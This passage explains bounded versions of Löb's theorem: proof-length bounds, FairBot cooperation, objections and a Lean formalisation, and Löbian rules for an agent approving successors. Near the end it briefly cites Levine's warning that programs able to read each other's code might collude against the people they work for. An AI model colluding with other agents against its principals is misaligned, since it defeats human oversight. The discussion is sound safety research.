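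The argument also needs a parametric form of the diagonal lemma, which gives a formula ψ(k) and a single proof that, for every k, ψ(k) is equivalent to a chosen claim about k and ψ(k) itself. Without this, the argument would need a new self-referential sentence and a new proof for each k.

When φ(k) appears inside a box, it stands for the sentence with the digits of k written in place of the variable. The proof then uses four properties:

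- **Implication distribution.** S proves that if φ(k) → χ(k) has a proof of at most a characters, and φ(k) has one of at most b characters, then χ(k) has one of at most a + b characters plus a small overhead for the last step.
- **Quantifier distribution.** If S has a proof of ∀k φ(k), then S proves that φ(k) has a proof for each k, whose length is at most a constant times log k. The proof of the general statement has a fixed length, and substituting a particular k adds only its digits, a fixed number of times.
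- **Bounded necessitation.** If S has a proof of φ with at most m characters, then S ⊢ □_m φ.
- **Bounded inner necessitation.** S proves that if φ(k) has a proof of at most m characters, then the sentence □_m φ(k) has a proof of at most E(m) characters.

Each condition in Critch's theorem except quantifier distribution corresponds to one of Löb's three conditions. Quantifier distribution lets a single general theorem yield a short proof about any particular agent.

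### The proof, with lengths

Choose a computable function g(k) that eventually exceeds every multiple of log k but is small enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The condition on f ensures that such a function exists. Let h(k) = E(g(k)), and let r(k) be a multiple of log k large enough to cover the overheads in lines 2 to 5. In the lines below, f, g, h and r stand for the values of these functions at k.

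Suppose that S ⊢ ∀k (□_f p(k) → p(k)).

1. S ⊢ ∀k (ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))), by the parametric diagonal lemma.
2. S ⊢ ∀k □_r (ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))), by bounded necessitation and quantifier distribution, applied to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. S ⊢ ∀k (□_g ψ(k) → □_(g+r) (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))), by implication distribution.
4. S ⊢ ∀k (□_g ψ(k) → □_h □_g ψ(k)), by bounded inner necessitation.
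5. S ⊢ ∀k (□_g ψ(k) → □_(g+h+r) p(k)), from lines 3 and 4 by implication distribution.
6. S ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k)), where k₁ is a number beyond which g + h + r is at most f.
7. S ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)), from line 6 and the supposition.
8. S ⊢ ∀k > k₁ ψ(k), by the right-to-left half of line 1.
9. S ⊢ ∀k > k₁ □_s ψ(k), where s is another multiple of log k, by bounded necessitation and quantifier distribution applied to line 8.
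10. S ⊢ ∀k > k̂ □_g ψ(k), where k̂ is a number at least as large as k₁ beyond which s is at most g.
11. S ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k), from lines 7 and 10.

This is Löb's argument with two extra lines, 6 and 10, that compare lengths. Line 6 needs g to be small. Given a proof of ψ(k) with g characters, we can build a proof of p(k), but the new proof has to include a check of the first one, which takes up to h characters. The new proof must fit within f characters, because the supposition covers only proofs that short. S itself must prove that it fits for every k above k₁, a requirement Levine calls "internal domination".

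g must be large for line 10 to work, because ψ(k) mentions only proofs of up to g characters, and the proof of ψ(k) from line 9 has to be one of them. The length of that proof is some multiple of log k, but the multiple isn't known until the proof is written. g has to be defined before then, because the proof contains ψ, which contains the definition of g. Critch therefore needed a g that grows faster than any multiple of log k.

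The same argument fails for a single fixed sentence and a single limit, because the proof of the supposition is too long for the limit. In Critch's theorem, one proof of fixed length covers the supposition for every k. The limits grow with k, so eventually the whole argument, including its use of the supposition, is much shorter than the limit.

### A threshold with invented constants

The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its value. To see what determines the threshold, suppose r and s are both 1,000 log₂ k, E(m) = 10m, and f(k) = k. These constants are illustrative, not measured from any real proof system.

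With s known, g can be just as large, so let g = 1,000 log₂ k. Then h = 10,000 log₂ k, and line 6 requires

1,000 log₂ k + 10,000 log₂ k + 1,000 log₂ k ≤ k,

or 12,000 log₂ k ≤ k. Apart from the trivial case k = 1, this first holds at k = 212,354, and it holds for every larger k.

| Budget k | g | h | g + h + r | Within k? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16,610 | 166,096 | 199,316 | No |
| 212,354 | 17,696 | 176,961 | 212,353 | Yes |
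| 1,000,000 | 19,932 | 199,316 | 239,179 | Yes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 29,897 | 298,974 | 358,768 | Yes |

Most of the proof's length comes from h, the number of characters needed to check that a proof exists. If this check took ten times as many characters, with E(m) = 100m, the threshold would rise to about 2.15 million. With E(m) = m², it would be about 883 million. Above the threshold, the margin grows quickly because the proof lengthens only with the logarithm of the budget. An agent with a budget of a billion characters has room for a proof nearly 3,000 times as long as the one it needs.

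The true threshold for a standard system is unknown. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves by computer that a threshold exists for a concrete version of PA, using a polynomial of degree 16 as E, but does not calculate it. Levine lists finding the threshold as an open problem in mathematics for AI safety, and suggests starting with a weak system and two specific agents and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

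### FairBot with a limited budget

FairBot_k is a version of FairBot that always stops. It reads its opponent's source code and checks every string of up to k characters. It cooperates if one of them is a proof in S that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot_k, and defects otherwise.

Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". When FairBot_k plays against a copy of itself, each of them searches for a proof of p(k). S can read from the code that such a proof within k characters would make both copies cooperate, so it has a uniform proof of

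∀k (□_k p(k) → p(k)).

The theorem with f(k) = k implies that S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The proof must also be short enough for the agents to find, and line 5 shows that it is. Above the threshold, ψ(k) has a proof of at most g characters, so p(k) has a proof of at most g + h + r characters, which is within k. With the constants invented above, two copies with a budget of 1,000,000 characters would cooperate because each would find a proof of at most 239,179 characters.

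If S is sound, FairBot_k never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, for any k, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will too. It does not have to compare source code, so it can also cooperate with agents written differently. Critch showed, for example, that FairBots with different values of k cooperate with each other once both values are large enough, provided that each one's proof search limit is raised slightly to allow for the size of the opponent's code.

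In several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies would do, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the search would find nothing and the copies would defect. The most common reason they gave was an infinite regress. They argued that to cooperate, the first copy would have to prove that the second would find a proof that the first would find a proof, and so on, and that no finite proof could contain the whole chain.

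A proof of p(k) can avoid the regress by using the general fact that any short enough proof of p(k) leads to cooperation, so it doesn't have to follow the searches step by step. For FairBot, the self-referential sentence ψ(k) amounts to "if this sentence has a short proof, the two copies will cooperate". Lines 2 to 5 show that a short proof of ψ(k) would yield a proof of cooperation. The agents act on such proofs, so they would cooperate, which means ψ(k) is true. This reasoning is itself a short proof of ψ(k), and cooperation follows. The argument never nests boxes more than two deep.

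Critch and colleagues describe two other common ways of thinking about the puzzle, neither of which resolves it. Some people try to reduce the case of k to smaller budgets, as players of a repeated game reason backward from the last round. This fails because FairBot_k bases its decision on what another agent with budget k will do, so there is no smaller case to start from. Others conclude that both outcomes are possible because cooperation and defection each seem consistent with the code. But the code is deterministic and always stops, so only one outcome can occur for each k, and the theorem shows which one when k is large.

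A small proof budget can reverse an agent's choice even in simple cases. Critch and colleagues describe an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, the agent cooperates if k is 10, because proving that the program will defect takes more than 10 characters. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it should find the proof and defect.

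Two copies of this second agent defect against each other when k is large, even though each cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other defects. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with p(k) now the sentence that the agent defects against its copy. A short proof of p(k) would make both copies defect, so by the theorem such a proof exists. The provable outcome depends on which action the code makes conditional on a proof, not on which outcome the agents' designers would prefer.

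Critch's blog posts describe an even stranger program, IndignationBot, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and otherwise cooperates. Suppose it meets a program that always cooperates, and let p(k) be the sentence that IndignationBot defects. If p(k) has a proof, a few more characters turn it into a proof of "if IndignationBot cooperates, its opponent will defect", which is true because its first half is false. IndignationBot then finds this longer proof and defects. Setting f(k) to about half of k leaves room for the extra characters. By the theorem, IndignationBot defects against the program that always cooperates once its budget is large enough.

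The theorem concerns the length of proofs, not the time it takes to find them. An agent that tries strings in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so it could not finish even for the short proofs in the example. But the argument does not depend on the order of the search. As Critch and colleagues point out, an agent that tried the right proof first would cooperate in a fraction of a second.

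The theorem also leaves part of the 2014 work without a bounded counterpart. Bárász and colleagues had studied a family of agents that reason about provability, including some that combine several proof searches. In 2021 they added a note to their paper saying that bounded analogues of its results had yet to be proved. In 2022 Critch and colleagues thought the approach was promising but were unsure whether existing results in logic were enough for all of these agents.

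### The obstacle under a length limit

Nothing in the theorem requires p(k) to be about an agent, or even to depend on k. Let p(k) be the false sentence ⊥ for every k, and let f(k) = k. The hypothesis of the theorem becomes

S ⊢ ∀k (□_k ⊥ → ⊥),

which amounts to S proving its own consistency. By the theorem, S then proves ⊥ for every k above the threshold, and is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem again. In its announcement, MIRI concluded that bounded agents face obstacles to reasoning about themselves similar to those that unbounded agents face, and can gain some of the same benefits.

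A parent meets this obstacle when it tries to trust a successor whose budget will grow. At the dam, let Safe(k, a) mean that the river stays within its banks on day k if the gate is open to a. Suppose that the successor starts with a budget of 1,000,000 characters and gains one character a day. To trust whatever the successor might prove about an opening of 70, the parent needs

∀k (□_(1,000,000+k) Safe(k, 70) → Safe(k, 70)).

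This statement has the form that Critch's theorem covers. It does not reduce to an instance of the original soundness schema, because the successor's proofs are limited in length each day and the sentence they prove changes from day to day. If S proves the statement, then S also proves that an opening of 70 is safe on every day after some threshold, even if that opening would flood the valley. With the invented constants, g + h + r is always below the successor's budget, so the threshold would come almost at once.

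S can prove the corresponding statement about FairBot because FairBot's code makes FairBot_k cooperate when it finds a proof that FairBot_k cooperates. The parent can't derive the implication from the successor's code in the same way, because a proof that an opening is safe has no effect on the river. If the parent could still prove the implication for every day, it would already have to know that the opening is safe on all but finitely many days.

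The result is different if the budget stays at 1,000,000 characters forever. A constant does not outgrow log k, so Critch's theorem does not apply, and S can prove

∀k (□_1,000,000 Safe(k, 70) → Safe(k, 70))

with the truth definitions that Pudlák used. But the parent still has to fit this certificate into its own budget.

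## Objections, repairs and machine-checked versions, 2016 to 2026

By Critch's theorem, S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold k̂. This helps a real FairBot_k only if k̂ is an ordinary number and is small enough that a computer's memory can exceed it. In 2016, Patrick Stevens questioned whether k̂ is an ordinary number. Whether it is small enough is still an open question.

### Could the threshold be a nonstandard number?

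PA's axioms also hold of structures with extra, nonstandard elements, so, as Stevens pointed out, an agent reasoning in PA cannot tell which structure it is reasoning about. He therefore read every quantifier in the theorem, including the one for k̂, as ranging over some such structure. The threshold k̂ could then be one of the extra elements, in which case the theorem would cover only budgets larger than any ordinary number, and two real FairBots might defect at every budget anyone could give them.

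The proofs might be nonstandard too. Suppose that a₀ is an axiom and that S proves a₀ → a₁, a₁ → a₂ and so on. Writing out these steps in order gives a proof of, for example, a₁₀₀. In a nonstandard structure, the same construction also gives an object that satisfies PA's definition of a proof of a_K, where K is one of the extra elements, though nobody could write that proof down. Stevens accepted that Critch's theorem and its proof might be correct, and doubted only the application to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which needs an ordinary k̂.

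The objection fails because of where k̂ stands in the theorem. Critch concluded that there is a number k̂ such that S ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k). The words "there is a number" come before the ⊢, so they belong to ordinary mathematics about S, and the sentence that S proves contains the digits of k̂. A nonstandard number has no finite string of digits, so it can't appear in a proof. Stevens would have had a point if Critch had reached only the weaker conclusion

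S ⊢ ∃K ∀k > K p(k).

For example, if S is consistent, then so is the system S + □⊥. This system proves that there is some K such that, for every k > K, S has a proof of a contradiction at most k characters long. But for each particular k, it also proves, by checking every string of at most k characters, that S has no such proof.

The limit on length rules out nonstandard proofs. For an ordinary k, PA can list the finitely many texts of up to k characters, so no nonstandard element can count as a proof that short. Critch counted characters, but Stevens described the limit as a number of lines, which would not rule out nonstandard proofs because a single line could be nonstandardly long. FairBot_k also checks actual texts on an actual machine, so its operation does not depend on which structure PA describes.

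Critch revised the preprint in August 2016, a month after Stevens wrote, but kept the threshold outside the ⊢ and did not mention the objection. The 2019 journal version has a new title and abstract and adds a citation to Pudlák's 1986 paper on short consistency proofs, but it does not cite Stevens. In 2022, Critch and colleagues restated the journal's theorem and specified that the threshold belongs to ℕ, the set of ordinary whole numbers. This wording excludes Stevens's reading, whether or not they meant it as a reply.

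### Growth that S itself can prove

The theorem does have a gap close to the one Stevens suspected. It requires only that f(k) eventually exceed E(c·log k) for every constant c, which a mathematician can establish from outside S. But lines 6 and 10 of the proof need S itself to prove such comparisons, which Levine calls internal domination. One computable function can eventually exceed another without S being able to prove it.

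The theorem is false without this requirement. A counterexample adapts a trick that logicians have used since about 1960. Suppose that S is consistent and that E is linear, and let a program compute f(k) as follows:

- Check every text of up to k characters.
- If none of them is a proof of ⊥ in S, output k.
- Otherwise, output 0.

Since S is consistent, f(k) is in fact always k, which outgrows every multiple of log k. Now let p(k) be ⊥ for every k. The theorem's hypothesis becomes

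S ⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) ⊥ → ⊥),

and S can prove this by considering two cases. If S has no contradiction of up to k characters, then f(k) is k, and □_f(k) ⊥ is false. If S has one, then f(k) is 0, and no proof has zero characters. The hypothesis therefore holds, and the theorem would imply that S proves ⊥, although S is consistent.

The argument fails at line 6, because S would have to prove its own consistency to prove that f(k) is positive for every k above some k₁. Adding internal domination to the hypotheses removes the counterexample and makes lines 6 and 10 valid. The theorem then depends on how a program computes f, as well as on the values of f. If the program outputs k, S can easily prove that f overtakes any fixed power of log k.

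The gap is therefore not a problem for FairBot_k, where f(k) is k, as long as S can also prove a suitable bound on E. Levine proposes to prove internal domination for one specific system and one specific coding of proofs as numbers, and then to apply what he calls the repaired cooperation argument. The repair presumably concerns these growth comparisons.

The 2022 restatement has a separate slip. Critch and colleagues required f(k) to exceed c·log k for *some* positive constant c, whereas Critch had required it in 2016 for *every* positive constant. The weaker condition allows f(k) to be half of log₂ k, rounded down, which is too small for a proof that contains the digits of k. The theorem would then fail for the reason given in the previous section. The slip does not affect the paper's results about agents, which set f(k) to k or half of k.

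### Four assumptions about the proof system

Critch and colleagues stated their results for any proof system that extends PA and meets four conditions:

- The system can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in a number of characters proportional to log k.
- Proofs can introduce abbreviations and expand them later.
- There is a constant e\* such that, for any proof of m characters, the system has another proof, of at most e\*·m characters, that checks the first one step by step and verifies that it is valid.

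Any system that extends PA meets the first condition, and a designer can ensure that the two conditions on notation hold. The condition on the effort needed to check a proof is harder to establish. In 2016 Critch called linear growth in this effort only a reasonable expectation, and the 2022 paper inferred it from the speed at which computers check proofs.

But a proof that a computation succeeds can have many more characters than the computation has steps. A computer may change only a few bits of its memory at each step. A proof in arithmetic has to describe the computation with numbers, and a number that codes an m-character text is about m characters long. If the proof wrote out such a number at each of m steps, it would have about m² characters. Shorter descriptions may exist, but someone has to construct them and prove that they work.

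### A concrete system with a polynomial bound

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved a bounded Löb theorem in Lean 4, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs. They proved it for one fully specified system, which is Peano arithmetic (PA) with two extra constants that stand for cooperating and defecting. An added axiom says that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which.

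A proof in this system is a tree of steps, each with a finite set of formulas. The proof's length is the total number of symbols in it, so a formula that appears in ten steps counts ten times. Numbers are written in binary, and the system has no abbreviations.

Duclaux and colleagues replaced the linear bound on proof checking with a polynomial bound, which they proved. If a sentence φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, then S proves □_ℓ φ in at most P(ℓ) symbols, where P is a polynomial of degree 16. When φ is a sentence about k, S can itself prove that this holds for every k, as line 4 of the bounded argument requires.

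A bound of this size is enough because line 4 applies it only to very short proofs of at most g characters, and g needs to grow only slightly faster than log k. If g is (log k)², the bound on the check is about a constant times (log k)³². This is huge for any practical k, but k outgrows every fixed power of log k, so the whole argument fits within the budget once k is large enough.

The bound raises the threshold to about 2.6 × 10⁸⁷ characters, using the invented constants from the earlier table but with E(m) = m¹⁶. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. However, m¹⁶ is only an upper limit on what checking requires, and the true requirement could be much lower.

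In the Lean version, if S ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□_k p(k) → p(k)), then there is a number k₂ such that p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above k₂. Since k₂ is an ordinary number, a proof fits within the budget of every agent whose budget exceeds k₂. This directly settles Stevens's worry for this system. The theorem also avoids the counterexample about growth because it sets f(k) = k.

The first 23,000 lines of Lean proved the bounded theorem and FairBot_k's cooperation with its copy on the assumption that S can verify its own proofs efficiently enough. Proving that assumption took another 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines in total. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code in about two months. Because Lean's kernel checks every proof, a reader who trusts Lean and the underlying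 logic library needs to check only that the theorem statements and the ten definitions they rest on mean what they should.

### Results the Lean proofs settle

The formalisation corrects an answer in the 2022 paper. IndignationBot appears there in an exercise, under the name DIMCID, and the printed answer is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. It actually defects, for the reason given in the previous section. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that, for any opponent, DIMCID defects once its budget is large enough.

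They also settle what happens when FairBot_k meets CupodBot, the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that FairBot_k defects and CupodBot cooperates. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code of one program gives the other, but they noted in their 2022 paper that this symmetry might break down inside the proof checker, which need not treat the two words alike.

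Duclaux and colleagues designed their proof system to be symmetric between the two constants. The axiom about the constants treats them alike, and every symbol adds the same amount to the length of a proof, so exchanging the constants turns any proof into another proof of the same length. FairBot_k's search therefore succeeds exactly when CupodBot's does, and the two programs take opposite actions. Since FairBot_k never cooperates with a program that defects against it, FairBot_k must be the one that defects. This holds for every k, but the argument depends on the proof system having this symmetry.

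### Proving that a search has failed

Lean verifies the outcome for 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. In the other nine, the outcome depends on how hard it is to prove that a proof search has failed. Bounded Löb arguments show that certain proofs exist but do not help to prove that none exists.

A sound proof system S can't always prove within a given budget that a search of the same budget fails. One example is a program that searches S for a proof, at most k characters long, that it will defect. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. Since S is sound, the search fails and the program defects. The sentence "this program defects" is therefore true but has no proof in S of at most k characters. If S could always certify a failed search within the search's budget, it would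 have such a proof.

One undecided pairing is between FairBot_k and a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. This program identifies CupodBot by searching for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's. FairBot_k's code is different and S is sound, so the search fails and the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot_k needs a proof of at most k characters that the search fails, and that proof has to rule out S proving a false sentence within k characters.

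Such a proof would almost be a proof of Con_S(k), the sentence that S has no contradiction of up to k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show that if FairBot_k finds one, then S can prove its own consistency up to a length slightly below k, using only slightly more than k symbols. It is unknown whether S has consistency proofs this short, and Friedman's and Pudlák's lower bound of n^ε does not exclude them. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove that both programs cooperate if FairBot_k's proof fits within the budget, and that FairBot_k defects against a cooperator if it does not. They report defection by default and label this a convention, though Pudlák's constructions also make defection seem more likely.

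The same question affects PrudentBot, a program that Bárász and colleagues introduced in 2014. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. When the opponent searches for proofs, proving the second condition requires showing that a search fails. The original PrudentBot does this in a stronger system, PA with the axiom that PA is consistent. The bounded version uses one proof system and one budget for both proofs. Two copies with large budgets cooperate if the proofs of failure fit within those budgets, and defect otherwise.

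### A threshold without a number

Even where Lean verifies that FairBot_k cooperates, the threshold usually remains unknown, partly because Duclaux and colleagues often use Gödel's completeness theorem to show that short proofs exist. The theorem says that a sentence has a proof if it holds in every structure that satisfies the axioms. When FairBot_k faces a program that always cooperates, for example, the sentence "for every k, this program cooperates with FairBot_k" holds in every such structure, including the nonstandard ones that troubled Stevens. S therefore has a proof of this sentence, of some length N. Applying the sentence to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k to that length, so FairBot_k finds a proof once k is large enough, but the argument does not give N and so does not give the threshold.

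Levine asks for the missing numbers in a more general form. Suppose that S proves □P → P in at most k characters, where k no longer denotes an agent's budget. By Löb's theorem, S also proves P. Levine's open problem is to find the least function F_S such that S always has a proof of P with at most F_S(k, |P|) characters, where |P| is the length of P.

The ten-line proof of Löb's theorem gives a rough upper bound. Its first eight lines use the given proof of □P → P, together with some reasoning about P whose length depends only on S and |P|. If q is the length of that extra reasoning, S proves the self-referential sentence L in about m = k + q characters. At line 9, S has to verify that this proof exists, which takes up to E(m) characters. The proof of P is therefore about

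m + E(m)

characters long. If E is a polynomial, and q grows at most polynomially with |P|, then this bound is polynomial too. The exact constants are still missing, and a different proof of Löb's theorem might avoid the expensive check. Levine writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

Suppose a designer can let two FairBots search proofs of up to a billion characters each. The bounded theorem guarantees that they cooperate if the threshold is below a billion, as it is with the invented constants and E(m) = 10m. If the threshold were 2.6 × 10⁸⁷, the theorem would not guarantee cooperation at that limit. They might still find some other short proof and cooperate, or they might defect. The designer cannot find out by running them in their original form, because the search would never finish in practice.

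Critch and colleagues conjectured that two FairBots that search more selectively could find the proof and cooperate on an ordinary retail computer. The Lean development proves what the programs do without running them, so it does not test this conjecture. Levine also asks whether, across a family of agents, the threshold grows polynomially with the length of their code. If it grew exponentially, an exact threshold for two short FairBots would be of little use for designing larger programs.

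## Löbian arguments for approving successors, 2016 to 2026

Critch's theorem applies to any statement p(k), so p(k) can say that a successor with a proof budget of k characters behaves safely. To use the theorem, the parent needs a uniform proof of

∀k (□_k p(k) → p(k)).

What the conclusion is worth to the parent depends on where this proof comes from.

### Trust by axiom and trust by design

The designers could add the statement to the parent's axioms, with the box standing for proofs in the enlarged system. The parent would then trust a successor that uses the same axioms. By Critch's theorem, the enlarged system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, whatever the successor does. If the successor's code opens the floodgate fully every day, the system can also refute p(k) from the code, so the enlarged system is inconsistent.

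Limiting the axiom to budgets of up to a trillion characters does not help if the threshold is lower, because Critch's argument still works for every budget in between. The axiom would also give the enlarged system very short proofs of its own consistency up to great lengths, which Pudlák's lower bound rules out for any consistent system. The designers could avoid the contradiction by letting the box stand for proofs in the original system, but the successor would then have weaker axioms than its parent, as in the descending chains.

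The successor's code can also supply the uniform proof. Suppose the successor consists of two controllers, each with a budget of k, for two gates on the same river. The river stays within its banks if both gates open only halfway. Each controller follows FairBot's rule, opening its gate halfway if it finds a proof that the other will do the same, and otherwise opening it fully to protect its own reservoir. Here p(k) is the statement that both gates open halfway. S can prove from the code that a short proof of p(k) would make p(k) true, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, S proves p(k) for all large k. If S is sound, p(k) is then true for those k.

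Once S has one proof that covers every k above the threshold, a certificate for a particular successor adds only a few copies of the digits of k to the proof's length. Going from a budget of a million characters to a trillion adds about 20 binary digits per copy. But the certificate establishes only one fact about the successor's behaviour and does not show that anything else the successor might prove is true. A designer who controls both gates could simply program them to open halfway. The Löbian argument is useful when a program must be able to refuse, for example because the program it will deal with is not known in advance.

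### A weaker agent and a stronger one

A second theorem in Critch's 2016 paper comes closest to formally describing a weaker agent reasoning about a stronger one. In it, two agents, A_m and B_n, play the Prisoner's Dilemma with budgets m and n, which may be very different. Each agent also gets an allowance that depends on the length of its opponent's code, since a proof about a program has to mention the program.

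Let G be an increasing function, and let ℓ be the length of the opponent's source code. A_m is *G-fair* if S proves

□_(m+G(ℓ)) (the opponent cooperates with A_m) → A_m cooperates with the opponent.

A_m therefore cooperates if there is a proof within the enlarged budget that its opponent cooperates. The condition also allows A_m to cooperate for other reasons, so a program that always cooperates is G-fair.

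**Unequal budgets.** Suppose that E(c·log k) grows more slowly than k for every constant c. Choose a function f that grows faster than each E(c·log k) but more slowly than k, and let G satisfy

G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ).

Then for any G-fair agents A and B there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both above r.

The proof applies the bounded Löb theorem to a statement about all large budgets at once:

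1. Let p(k) say that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above k. Suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters.
2. Substituting particular values of m and n gives a proof about one pair of agents. By Critch's count, each substitution at most doubles the length and adds some digits, so the new proof has at most 4f(k) + 2 log₂ m + log₂ n characters, plus a constant.
3. B_n can search up to n + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of A_m's code. That code contains the digits of m, so ℓ is greater than log₂ m and G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(m). The allowance covers 4f(k) + 2 log₂ m, and n covers the rest.
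4. B_n therefore finds the proof and cooperates. The same reasoning applies to A_m, so p(k) is true.
5. S can prove all this for every k above some point, so it proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) there. By the bounded Löb theorem, p(k) holds for all large k.

Step 3 also needs f to be increasing, which Critch's statement of the theorem leaves out.

For example, let E be linear and let f(k) = (log₂ k)². Then f(2^ℓ) = ℓ², so G(ℓ) must exceed 6ℓ². If the stronger agent is a 1,000-character program with a budget of 2⁴⁰ characters (about 1.1 trillion), the weaker agent needs an allowance of about 6 million characters to deal with it, far less than the stronger agent's budget. The allowance is this large mostly because G depends only on the program's length, and a 1,000-character program could have a budget of up to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If the allowance could depend on the budget itself, 6f(2⁴⁰), or 9,600 characters,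 would be enough for step 3.

Blanket trust requires a longer proof. If the lower bound is n/(log₂ n)² with a hidden constant of 1, a certificate that every proof of up to 2⁴⁰ characters is correct needs at least 687 million characters. This comparison is an inference, since Critch's paper does not discuss the proof length needed for blanket trust. The theorem guarantees only that the stronger agent cooperates in one game, and only if both budgets exceed r, which nobody has computed. The weaker agent's budget must exceed r before the allowance is added.

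The figure of 6 million characters also depends on E being linear. Duclaux and colleagues proved only a polynomial bound of degree 16 for their system. If E(m) = m¹⁶, f could be (log₂ k)¹⁷, and the allowance for the same program would be 6 × 10⁵¹ characters. Checking proofs may actually take far less work than the bound allows. In their tables of outcomes, all programs have the same budget, so the tables do not cover a weak agent that meets a strong one.

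One could apply the theorem to succession by treating handing over control as the parent's cooperative move and behaving well as the successor's. Both agents then do their part if each can prove that the other will. But the theorem does not show that the result is good for anyone else. Levine warns that programs able to read each other might collude against the people they work for.

### The chocolate problem

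The LessWrong user cousin_it treated approval as a form of cooperation in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017). In this model, a program X must answer either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. Saying yes to chocolate stands for safe behaviour. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes, every successor that those accept says yes, and so on; otherwise it is a *loser*. X can find out whether PA proves any given sentence, with no limit on proof length.

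Some simple winners always say yes to chocolate and either refuse all successors or accept only exact copies. A more flexible program accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y is a winner, but the Löbian obstacle prevents this program from accepting itself.

In cousin_it's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma, refusing all successors corresponds to defecting, and accepting only copies corresponds to cooperating only with copies. The obvious counterpart of FairBot's strategy is to accept Y if PA proves the sentence φ, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This rule accepts X itself, but it also accepts every loser. If PA proves φ, then X accepts Y. Since a winner accepts only winners, Y must be a winner if X is, so φ is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, and X accepts Y whatever Y does. A limit on proof length would not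 prevent this, because by the same reasoning and Critch's theorem, a version of X with budget k accepts any given loser once k is large enough.

In cousin_it's improved rule, X always says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, neither can Y. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on.

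If PA is sound, X is a winner. X is written to say yes to chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. Neither can any successor it accepts, so X cannot lose in two steps. Then its successors cannot lose in two steps either, and so on. The rule accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. It also accepts exact copies of X, because a copy cannot lose sooner than X. The argument that led to accepting losers no longer works, because the fact that X accepts Y shows only that Y cannot lose within n steps if X cannot lose within n + 1, which is one step short of what the rule requires.

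The post adds that X accepts modified versions of itself. This can be shown with Löb's theorem. Let X′ follow the same rule in different code, and let θ be the statement that X′ cannot lose in fewer steps than X. Suppose PA proves θ. If X′ accepts Y, PA proves that Y cannot lose sooner than X′, and so that Y cannot lose sooner than X. X therefore accepts Y too. Since X accepts every successor that X′ accepts, X′ cannot lose sooner than X, which is θ. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □θ → θ and, by Löb's theorem, θ.

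The post does not address limits on proof length, and with such limits this argument no longer covers a successor that can search longer proofs than its parent. Suppose that X can search proofs of up to m characters and X′ can search proofs of up to n. X′ may accept Y because of an n-character proof. X has to join that proof to the proof of θ, so the combined proof is longer than n characters. The argument therefore works only if m exceeds n by at least the length of the proof of θ, which makes the successor less powerful than its parent.

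Wei Dai proposed a variant by email in which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that X also accepts. If PA is sound, every program in the chain says yes, because X would have accepted each of them directly. According to cousin_it, the first rule accepts a program that Wei Dai's rule rejects. With limits on proof length, Wei Dai's rule excludes any successor that uses a larger proof-length budget to approve programs its parent cannot.

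Neither rule causes procrastination in the chocolate problem, because every program has to say yes itself and cannot leave this to a successor. However, if cousin_it's rule is adapted to the goal of pressing a button at some time, it accepts a successor that always waits, because an agent that waits forever never reaches a step at which it has definitely lost. A deadline would turn waiting too long into a loss at a definite step, but the rule would still compare the successor only with X, so X itself must be built to press the button in time.

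### Proving that safety will be provable

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, returned to the chocolate problem with a different definition of a good program. James Payor credited the underlying idea to a LessWrong comment from 13 years earlier. In Payor's definition,

Good(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and □Good(Y) for every Y that X accepts.

A program is good only if its successors are *provably* good, in the same sense of "good". The definition refers to itself only inside the provability operator, so the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a definition exists. Löb's theorem makes all definitions that satisfy this self-referential equation provably equivalent, as one reader noticed after worrying that agents using different ones would not trust each other.

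Payor's agent takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when S proves Good(Y). To accept a copy of itself, it has to prove

∀Y (□Good(Y) → □Good(Y)),

which is trivial. The original definition would have required a step from □Good(Y) to Good(Y), but here both sides have a box.

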